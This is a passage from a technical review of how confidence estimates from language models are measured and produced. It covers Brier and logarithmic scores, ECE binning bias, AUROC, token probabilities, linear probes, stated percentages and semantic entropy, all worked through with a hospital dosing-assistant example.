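$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

When the assistant gives an answer with 0.9 confidence, the penalty is 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 0.6 confidence, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The average penalty over all 1,000 answers is 0.190.

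The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability $\pi$ and the system reports $p$, the expected cost is

$$\pi(1-p)^2 + (1-\pi)p^2 = (p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

The expected value of a proper score, such as the Brier score, is lowest when the reported confidence $p$ equals the true probability $\pi$ that the answer is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property, because a system that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gets an ECE of 0, even when it has information showing that some answers are more reliable than others.

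When all answers in a group have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

Group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the average. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy. For the assistant,

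$$0.190 = 0.0100 - 0.0024 + 0.1824$$

Reporting 0.76 for every answer makes the first two terms 0 and gives a Brier score of 0.1824. This is better than the original assistant's score, because the original's miscalibration adds more to its score than separating the answers into two groups subtracts. If the hospitals recalibrate by replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.7, they keep the benefit of that separation, the reliability term becomes 0, and the Brier score falls to 0.180. They should check the new numbers on fresh questions, since they chose them to fit these 1,000 answers.

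The logarithmic score is also proper. It equals $-\ln p$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but increases its logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. A wrong answer with confidence 1 has an infinite logarithmic score.

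### Ranking answers and withholding them

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

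In the example, 480 of the 760 correct answers and 120 of the 240 wrong ones have the higher of the two confidence levels. A randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability $\frac{480}{760} \times \frac{120}{240} = 0.316$, and the two tie with probability 0.5. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $0.316 + 0.25 = 0.566$. Recalibration doesn't change AUROC because the order of the answers stays the same.

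A curve of error against answer rate shows how much the ranking reduces errors when the assistant can withhold answers. The tester withholds the least confident answers first and plots the error rate among those that remain. Here the error rate is 24% when the assistant answers everything and 20% when it answers only the 600 questions in the more confident group. The area under this curve, called AURC, is 0.209 here and 0.24 for the assistant that always reports 0.76. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

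| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier | Logarithmic | AUROC | Error at 60% answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 20% |
| 0.76 for all | 0 | 0.1824 | 0.551 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.545 | 0.566 | 20% |

Each score suits a different practical question:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Can a nurse read 0.9 as a 90% chance? | Reliability diagram, with ECE as a summary |
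| Which of two sets of confidence values for the same answers gives better probabilities? | Brier score, or logarithmic score if confident errors matter most |
| Would a pharmacist find errors sooner by checking the least confident answers first? | AUROC |
| How many errors remain if the assistant passes 40% of questions to a pharmacist? | Curve of error against answer rate |

Researchers often report only some of these measures. In Ou and colleagues' survey table, most methods that derive confidence from agreement among repeated answers are evaluated only on ranking, which does not test calibration.

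Comparisons between systems that give different answers can also mislead. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3's answers in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language tested, 41.94%, but nearly the best Brier score among the non-English languages. The paper attributes this to a collapse in the model's ability and warns against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance. A model that is always wrong and always reports a confidence of 0.42 has a Brier score of 0.176, which is better than that of the dosing assistant that is right 76% of the time.

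### How bins and sample size change ECE

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all 1,000 of the assistant's answers fall into the upper bin. Their average confidence is 0.78 and their accuracy 0.76, so the ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.02. The overconfidence in one group nearly cancels the underconfidence in the other.

Narrow bins, by contrast, inflate ECE because they contain few answers. Even a perfectly calibrated system will rarely have exactly 80% correct in a small bin at 0.8, and these chance deviations never cancel because ECE adds up absolute differences. If a bin has true accuracy $a$ and $n$ answers, the expected gap is roughly $\sqrt{2a(1-a)/(\pi n)}$, where $\pi$ is now the constant 3.14. A perfectly calibrated assistant with the same two groups, at 0.8 and 0.7, has a true calibration error of zero, but its ECE would average about 0.015 in tests of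 1,000 answers and 0.048 in tests of 100.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With 200 examples and 15 bins of equal width, the measured error was consistently large. Bins containing equal numbers of examples gave less biased results. They also tested whether the bias affects which of three recalibration methods appears best for each of ten classifiers, using fitted curves as the reference. The standard binned score matched the reference for three classifiers. A version that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next matched it for seven.

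How much ECE varies with sample size and the number of bins depends on the data. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples from a set of 771 questions and found that average ECE fell from 0.263 with samples of 50 to 0.240 with samples of 500, while the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. Samples of 500 from such a small set overlap heavily, however, so they look more stable than independent tests would. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, differed by about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model mostly reported a few confidence values such as 95 and 100. By contrast, LLaMA-3's non-English ECE in *Beyond the Final Layer* stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with anywhere from 10 to 25 bins. Binning is unlikely to reverse a conclusion about a gap that large, but it can easily reverse one about a difference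 of 0.01.

Researchers are still looking for better estimators. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias of a squared version of ECE becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It also proposes an alternative based on ranking. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a fitted recalibration function. To estimate the average absolute gap, this function only needs to identify whether each confidence is too high or too low. Neither approach can provide information about errors missing from a small test set.

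### Confidence above 0.99

Suppose the assistant reports 0.999 confidence for 1,000 answers and 10 of them are wrong. It makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, yet its ECE of 0.009 looks excellent. If these answers were a tenth of a larger test, they would add just 0.0009 to the total ECE. A standard diagram with ten bins would also put them in the same bin as answers reported at 0.91.

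Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a gap at confidence $p$ should be measured relative to $1-p$, the error rate that the confidence implies. They propose the Calibrated Size Ratio:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

This ratio averages 1 for a calibrated system. For the 1,000 answers at 0.999 it is 10, so a calibrated system would need a test ten times as large to produce as many errors at that confidence. In the original example it is 1.5. For any test with at least one wrong answer, some confidence values keep ECE below $1/N$ while making this ratio arbitrarily large. However, the ratio is also 1 for the assistant that always reports 0.76, so it must be paired with a measure of discrimination.

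The number of errors is a noisy measure of calibration at high confidence. Among 1,000 calibrated answers given at 0.999 confidence, the expected number of errors is one, with a standard deviation of about one. Ten errors would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but two could easily occur by chance.

Reliably distinguishing a true accuracy of 0.99 from 0.999 takes hundreds of graded answers. One test grades 299 answers and passes the system only if all of them are correct. A system with accuracy 0.99 passes with probability $0.99^{299}$, or about 5%. But a system with accuracy 0.999 passes only 74% of the time, so hospitals using this test would reject about a quarter of such systems. Grading 628 answers and allowing up to two errors raises that pass rate to 97%, while a system with accuracy 0.99 still passes about 5% of the time.

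All 628 answers must come from the high-confidence group. If that group makes up a tenth of the assistant's output, a random sample would need about 6,300 answers to include that many. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.999 from 0.9999 takes ten times as many answers. The grading must also be nearly perfect, because a grader who wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers would make an accuracy of 0.999 look like 0.99.

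### Long answers

A report on a patient's medicines may contain dozens of claims, and a reader can't tell from a single confidence score for the whole report which of them are doubtful. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) notes that calibration methods based on reinforcement learning mostly assign one confidence score to each response.

Calibration on individual claims doesn't determine how often a whole answer is free of error. Suppose that every answer contains 20 claims, each with confidence 0.98, and that 98% of claims are correct, so the claims are perfectly calibrated. If errors are independent, $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the answers are free of error. If errors cluster so that each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the share is 98%.

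A model can also score well on whole answers but poorly on the individual claims in them. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), models that appeared well calibrated on whole answers had higher (worse) ECE and Brier scores on individual claims.

Grading claims in free text is error-prone, so *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) used tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices or translating DNA letters by a fixed rule. This let a program grade each number or letter by exact match. The study tested more than 50 language models and computed AUROC in two ways. Macro AUROC compares correct and wrong items from the whole test, while micro AUROC compares only items within the same answer.

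Suppose the 1,000 answers in the running example were instead claims, with the 600 at confidence 0.9 all in reports on common drugs and the 400 at 0.6 all in reports on rare ones. The macro-AUROC would be 0.566, but the micro-AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because all claims within a report have the same confidence. A reader could use the scores to identify the riskier reports, but not to find the errors in them. Amit and colleagues found that micro-AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7 on single items. Ranking worked better on larger units, such as whole rows of a matrix.

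The study also compared reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with otherwise identical models that do not. Reasoning increased accuracy and improved ECE by 61%, but lowered AUROC by 23%. A statistical analysis attributed the improvement in ECE to the higher accuracy alone. A developer who tracked only accuracy and ECE would therefore have missed the loss of discrimination.

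Answer length can distort these comparisons. Longer answers tend to have lower probability, and some automatic graders also penalize length because they score the overlap between an answer's words and those of a short reference. If a correct but wordy answer gets both low confidence and a failing grade, the confidence score appears to have detected an error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight confidence methods with seven graders and found that the ranking of the methods depended on the grader. Using an answer's length as the confidence score was competitive under word-overlap graders but came last when a language model did the grading. The language-model graders also agreed best with four human annotators who each checked the same 450 answers. Grading errors unrelated to confidence are less harmful,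 since they pull AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any method.

### Scoring the decisions that confidence supports

Hospitals use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, and the best system depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the earlier scoring rule, an error scores $-L$. For the same 1,000 answers, the threshold for answering is 0.75 when $L = 3$. The original assistant answers 600 questions and scores 120, while the one that always reports 0.76 answers everything and scores 40. When $L = 5$, the threshold rises to 0.83. The original assistant answers the same 600 questions but scores $-120$, while the uninformative one abstains throughout and scores 0. The recalibrated assistant matches the higher score in both cases.

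Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, propose a family of scores that averages over such costs. They use the costs in Chow's rule, 1 for an error and $\gamma$ for an abstention, and assume that the system follows the rule. The score averages the resulting cost over all values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. For free text, where the number of possible answers is large, the cost of one answer is

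$$\text{ECUAS}_1:\; u^2 + 2(1-u)w, \qquad \text{ECUAS}_0:\; u - w\ln u$$

where $u = 1-p$, and $w$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Both are proper scoring rules and need no bins. The authors recommend $n=0$ for high-stakes use.

In the running example, ECUAS₀ is 0.606 for the original assistant, 0.583 for the uninformative one and 0.578 after recalibration. The Brier score ranks them in the same order. Multiplying out the first formula shows that ECUAS₁ is the Brier score plus the error rate, so for a fixed set of answers the two always rank confidence values identically.

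The added error rate matters when systems give different answers. A model that is always wrong and always reports a confidence of 0 has perfect Brier and logarithmic scores, but its ECUAS is 1, the same as a system that never answers. ECUAS therefore avoids the problem that made LLaMA-3's Chinese answers look good.

ECUAS₀ also responds to errors at high confidence. For the 1,000 answers of which 10 are wrong, reporting a confidence of 0.999 instead of the calibrated 0.99 raises the Brier score by less than 1% but ECUAS₀ by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. This is because, with $n=0$, penalties for abstaining between 0.001 and 0.01 count as much as those between 0.1 and 1. The logarithmic score already has this advantage, since it rises by the same amount. Both scores also become infinite if a single answer with confidence 1 is wrong, unless the tester caps confidence below 1.

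The choice of score can change which confidence method looks better. On 455 trivia questions, Estienne and colleagues compared two methods for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probability of the answer's tokens and a percentage that the model stated when asked. The stated percentage had the lower ECE (0.049 against 0.066) and the lower ECUAS₁ (0.113 against 0.121), but its ECUAS₀ was more than twice as high (0.503 against 0.213). The model made fewer than 30 errors under either method, so a few very confident errors could account for much of the difference in ECUAS₀. For some other models, the best method changed when a language model replaced the human graders.

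ECUAS therefore does not depend on bins and allows fairer comparisons between systems, but telling 0.99 from 0.999 still takes as many graded answers as before. It also treats each answer as either right or wrong, so testers must still decide whether to score whole reports or single claims. A hospital that already knows its $L$ can skip the averaging and compute the cost at that one threshold. Estienne and colleagues accept that their scores may not be appropriate for a hospital that plans to set the threshold by trial on past cases and does not need probabilities.

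## Confidence from probabilities, activations and stated percentages

The scores in the previous section require a confidence for each answer. A developer can derive one from a single answer by reading the probabilities of its tokens, reading the model's internal activations, or asking the model for a percentage. Any user can ask for a percentage, but reading activations usually requires a copy of the model. Some providers return token probabilities and others don't. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI's and Claude's interfaces among those that don't.

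### Token probabilities

The product of an answer's token probabilities is its sequence likelihood. Because this falls with length, researchers often use the length-normalized likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

For the earlier answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the likelihood is 0.36 and the normalized value is 0.71. Calculating them requires almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities while writing.

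Length normalization can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. If a 20-token answer contains a single digit for the dose, and that digit has probability 0.3 while the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the normalized likelihood is 0.93, even though the model put 70% of its probability on other tokens in the digit's place.

Wording causes a different problem. Suppose a nurse asks the dosing assistant how often to give a drug, the correct interval is eight hours, and the model assigns these probabilities:

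| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "every 12 hours" | 0.30 |
| "every 8 hours" | 0.28 |
| "three times a day" | 0.24 |
| "8-hourly" | 0.18 |

The correct interval has a total probability of 0.70, but its three wordings share it. The wrong interval has only one wording, so it is the most probable string, and a system that always outputs the most probable string will get this question wrong. The probability of a meaning $m$ is a sum over the set $W(m)$ of all its wordings:

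$$P(m \mid q) = \sum_{a \in W(m)} P(a \mid q)$$

A developer can estimate this sum by sampling many answers (covered in the next section) or avoid the problem by making the model choose from fixed options.

The instructions in the prompt also affect how the probability divides among wordings. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and computed the normalized likelihood of each answer in different contexts. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the context changed the ranking of the answers as well as their likelihoods. Most of this change came from telling the model to give only a short answer, likely because much of the probability otherwise goes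 to full sentences.

Average ECE was about 0.31 in both contexts. The scores averaged below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt.

### The probability of "True"

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method that largely avoids the problem of wording. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true, and requests a one-word reply. The confidence comes from the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities:

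$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{False}}}}$$

If the logits are 2.0 for "True" and 0.5 for "False", the confidence is 0.82. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as capitalized forms, before comparing the two answers. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) has the model choose between options labeled A and B instead. Either way, the method requires a second, short pass through the model to generate one token.

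*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that this method had lower ECE than normalized likelihood on a set of science questions. ECE fell from 0.134 to 0.064 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but only from 0.383 to 0.339 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which is still too high to use the method's scores as probabilities. The same model also produces and judges the answer, so if it learned a wrong maximum dose in training, it may well rate that dose as true.

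### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, a developer can correct them afterward. Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues tested on neural networks in 2017, divides every logit $z_k$ by one number $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the options, and one below 1 concentrates it, but the order of the options stays the same. With two outcomes, such as correct and wrong, the formula raises the odds to the power $1/T$. At $T=2$, odds of 9:1 become 3:1, so a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.75. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of graded answers.

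For the dosing assistant's 1,000 test answers, the best temperature is about 1.47. It lowers 0.9 to 0.82, close to that group's accuracy of 0.80, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.57, even though 70% of those answers are correct. The first group needs a temperature above 1 and the second needs one below 1, so no single value can correct both. ECE falls only from 0.10 to 0.06, and AUROC doesn't change.

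Fitting a single parameter takes relatively few graded answers. In this example, the standard error of the corrected value of 0.82 would be about 0.05 with 100 answers and 0.016 with 1,000. The correction is much less certain at very high confidence levels. The same temperature turns 0.999 into 0.991 even if no test answer had confidence that high, and the developer would need hundreds of graded answers at that level to check the result. A temperature fitted on adult doses could also be wrong for newborn doses.

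### Linear probes on activations

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state or activations, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the last of these. A linear probe converts a hidden state $h$ into a confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves a hidden state for each, grades the answers, and fits the formula by logistic regression. Grading takes the most work. The fitted probe adds almost no computation, and if it reads the last token of the question, it can flag a problem before the model writes anything.

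Such probes can work well on questions similar to those in their training data. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the study removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states before fitting the probe. Predicting from prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

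A probe that reads only the question gives the same output whichever answer the model later samples. If the model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs, the probe should ideally output 0.7, even for the runs that go wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "capability calibration" for agreement with this success rate. Such a score helps in deciding which questions to send to a pharmacist, but it can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

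*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes that predict errors in medical answers still work on new sources of questions. The study used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and 5,848 answers graded by a second language model. The questions came from nine collections, including health websites, licensing exams and patient forums. The probe read 2,560 activation values from one layer at the end of the question. When training and test questions came from the same collection, AUROC averaged 0.624 and reached 0.846 on a set of African clinical questions. When they came from different collections, it averaged 0.558, only slightly better than chance.

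Training a probe on eight collections and testing it on the ninth gave 0.627, about the same as training on the ninth collection itself. Using only 250 of the 2,560 numbers raised this to 0.689, but 250 numbers picked at random gave 0.678, so most of the gain came from fitting fewer weights rather than from finding special signals of error. Probes trained on medical questions and tested on questions about a supplied passage, or the reverse, performed at chance.

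Individual results in this study are noisy because three of the nine test sets contained ten errors or fewer. Transfer worked better in *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions. The studies differ in model size and subject matter, so it is unclear which explains the difference in transfer. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a probe fitted on exam questions will work on its nurses' questions.

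### Where in the network uncertainty can be observed

Activations contain at least as much information as the output, because the model computes its output from them. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish four points where uncertainty can be observed: the updates that each part of the network adds to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each can be calculated from the one before, and each calculation discards information. For example, a model might give the same wrong answer to a math question in every sample even though its hidden state resembles those found when it is uncertain.

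To measure how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and adding one type of information at a time. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions and one multiple-choice test:

| Information available | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
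| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus updates from each part | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Hidden states added as much as 0.036 here, but at most 0.008 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average understates their value for high-stakes use, because in Qwen they helped most with confident errors, which a confidence threshold would let through.

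Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, also found that the gain from adding hidden states depends on the task. They first combined the output-side signals, including the text, token probabilities and agreement among samples, and then added hidden states. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, AUROC rose by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another. When the task was to spot invented identifiers for security weaknesses, the gain was 0.004 or less. The identifiers alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983 for one of the models, which left little for a hidden-state probe to improve, even if the probe performed well on its own.

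### Stated confidence

The third method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. It works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens of output. The relative increase is largest when the answer is very short. In tests where the model only had to output a category, Merdjanovska and colleagues reported that asking for a probability as well cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the category alone.

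The confidence percentages that models state tend to cluster on a few values. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify movie-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight different values on the whole dataset, and stated 95% for more than half of the sentences. This leaves few thresholds for deciding which answers to withhold. Withholding the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold withheld 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a developer who needed 98% had to withhold another 16% of all answers because the first threshold fell 0.1 percentage points short.

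If token probabilities are available, a developer can get finer values by averaging over the digits that the model could have written:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95%", but the probabilities for the tens digit are 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7, and those for the units digit are 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. Weighting each digit's value by its probability gives 86 for the tens and 4 for the units, so the confidence is 90%. This is approximate because it treats the digits as independent. On the movie reviews, the method reached 98% accuracy while withholding only 28.1% of answers.

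Stated confidence is also often too high. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. On difficult multiple-choice questions with images, average confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models. The gap was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and reached 59.6 points for the worst model. Answers with higher confidence were still generally more likely to be correct, so stated confidence was useful for ranking answers even where it was inaccurate as a probability.

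Using numbers at all may be part of the problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise found hedging words better calibrated than stated numbers, although token probabilities were better still on multiple-choice questions. But readers differ in how likely they take "probably" to mean.

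### Stated and internal confidence

A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two in 30 models and found only a weak association on average. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence from token probabilities. In the worst cases, the model stated high confidence on questions where its token probabilities were spread widely and accuracy was low.

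Experiments on activations suggest that models often contain information about whether an answer is correct that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in the hidden state that tracks correctness is perpendicular to the one that tracks stated confidence, so either can change without the other. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small group of network components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them considerably improved calibration, but stronger adjustments began to interfere with other useful computation.

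### How post-training changes calibration

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known measurement of this effect. On a subset of MMLU questions, the ECE of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training.

The two stages reward different behavior. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is an average logarithmic score and therefore a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model outputs A with probability $c$, its average reward is

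$$0.7c + 0.3(1-c) = 0.3 + 0.4c$$

This is highest at $c = 1$. The model then always outputs A, with a token probability of 1, but is right only 70% of the time. Rewarding honest confidence, which a later section covers, is one way to avoid this overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about pretraining from tokens to meanings. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right on only 60% of such questions, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording with that meaning. It can do this only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will divide among meanings. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, but not for models trained on rewards or preferences.

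They tested this in more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each question. Even the smallest pretrained models showed the good calibration described earlier. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version further trained on human-style preferences between answers. This suggests that the loss of calibration comes more from the training objective than from learning to follow instructions, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

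In the 30-model comparison, too, instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence than pretrained ones, and their calibration was worse. In some cases, however, their stated and internal confidence were more closely associated, so post-training doesn't always remove the information needed for ranking.

### How long reasoning changes calibration

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. The probability of the final answer then depends on those steps, which makes it harder to interpret. If the reasoning ends with "so the dose is 40 mg", the model will almost certainly repeat 40 mg in its answer. The high token probability then shows only that the answer agrees with the reasoning, which may be wrong.

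Reasoning can also break calibration over meanings, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models became underconfident on math problems when they reasoned step by step. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always correct but often appeared in a fairly small share of samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

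*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that more reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident when estimating how certain experts were about scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, its average estimate was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. On statements from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. However, the task measures whether the model overstates other people's certainty, and its confidence in its own answers could behave differently.

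### Comparing the methods on the same task

Yang and colleagues compared stated percentages, the probability of "True" and linear probes as estimates of a model's success rate on each question. They concluded that probes balance accuracy well against the computation needed to run them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that probes outperformed stated confidence. Both results favor probes only when the developer can access the activations and has enough graded answers to train on.

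Without activations, the choice between token probabilities and stated confidence depends on how they are measured. On the same answers, Kim and Kang found an average AUROC of 0.702 for stated confidence, higher than for the token score after the bare question (0.568) but lower than for the token score after the original prompt (0.757). Stated confidence had a worse average ECE (0.433) than either token score.

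Merdjanovska and colleagues got a different result with Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

Stated confidence was better than token probability on both measures here. But random numbers, which carry no information about which answers are wrong, had a lower ECE than the three real methods in the table, so a developer choosing by ECE alone would have picked them.

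## Confidence from agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also measure confidence by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. This needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot that samples its output. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a model works through a question several times and the system outputs the most common final answer. That answer's share of the samples can serve as its confidence. If the dosing assistant answers "every 8 hours" in seven of ten samples, "every 12 hours" in two and "every 6 hours" in one, it outputs "every 8 hours" with confidence 0.7.

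A system can count matching answers directly when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but the wording of free-text answers varies, so the system first has to group them by meaning.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, developed the best-known method of this kind, building on a 2023 paper by three of the same authors. It has four steps:

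1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges entailment. A new answer joins a group if it and the group's first answer entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
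4. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is low when one group has most of the probability:

$$\text{SE}(q) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\,\ln P(c \mid q)$$

Here $P(c \mid q)$ is the rescaled probability of group $c$. If token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead. For the ten answers above, the discrete entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80$ nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Other splits of ten answers give these values:

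| Group sizes | Entropy (nats) | Share of largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 | 0.1 |

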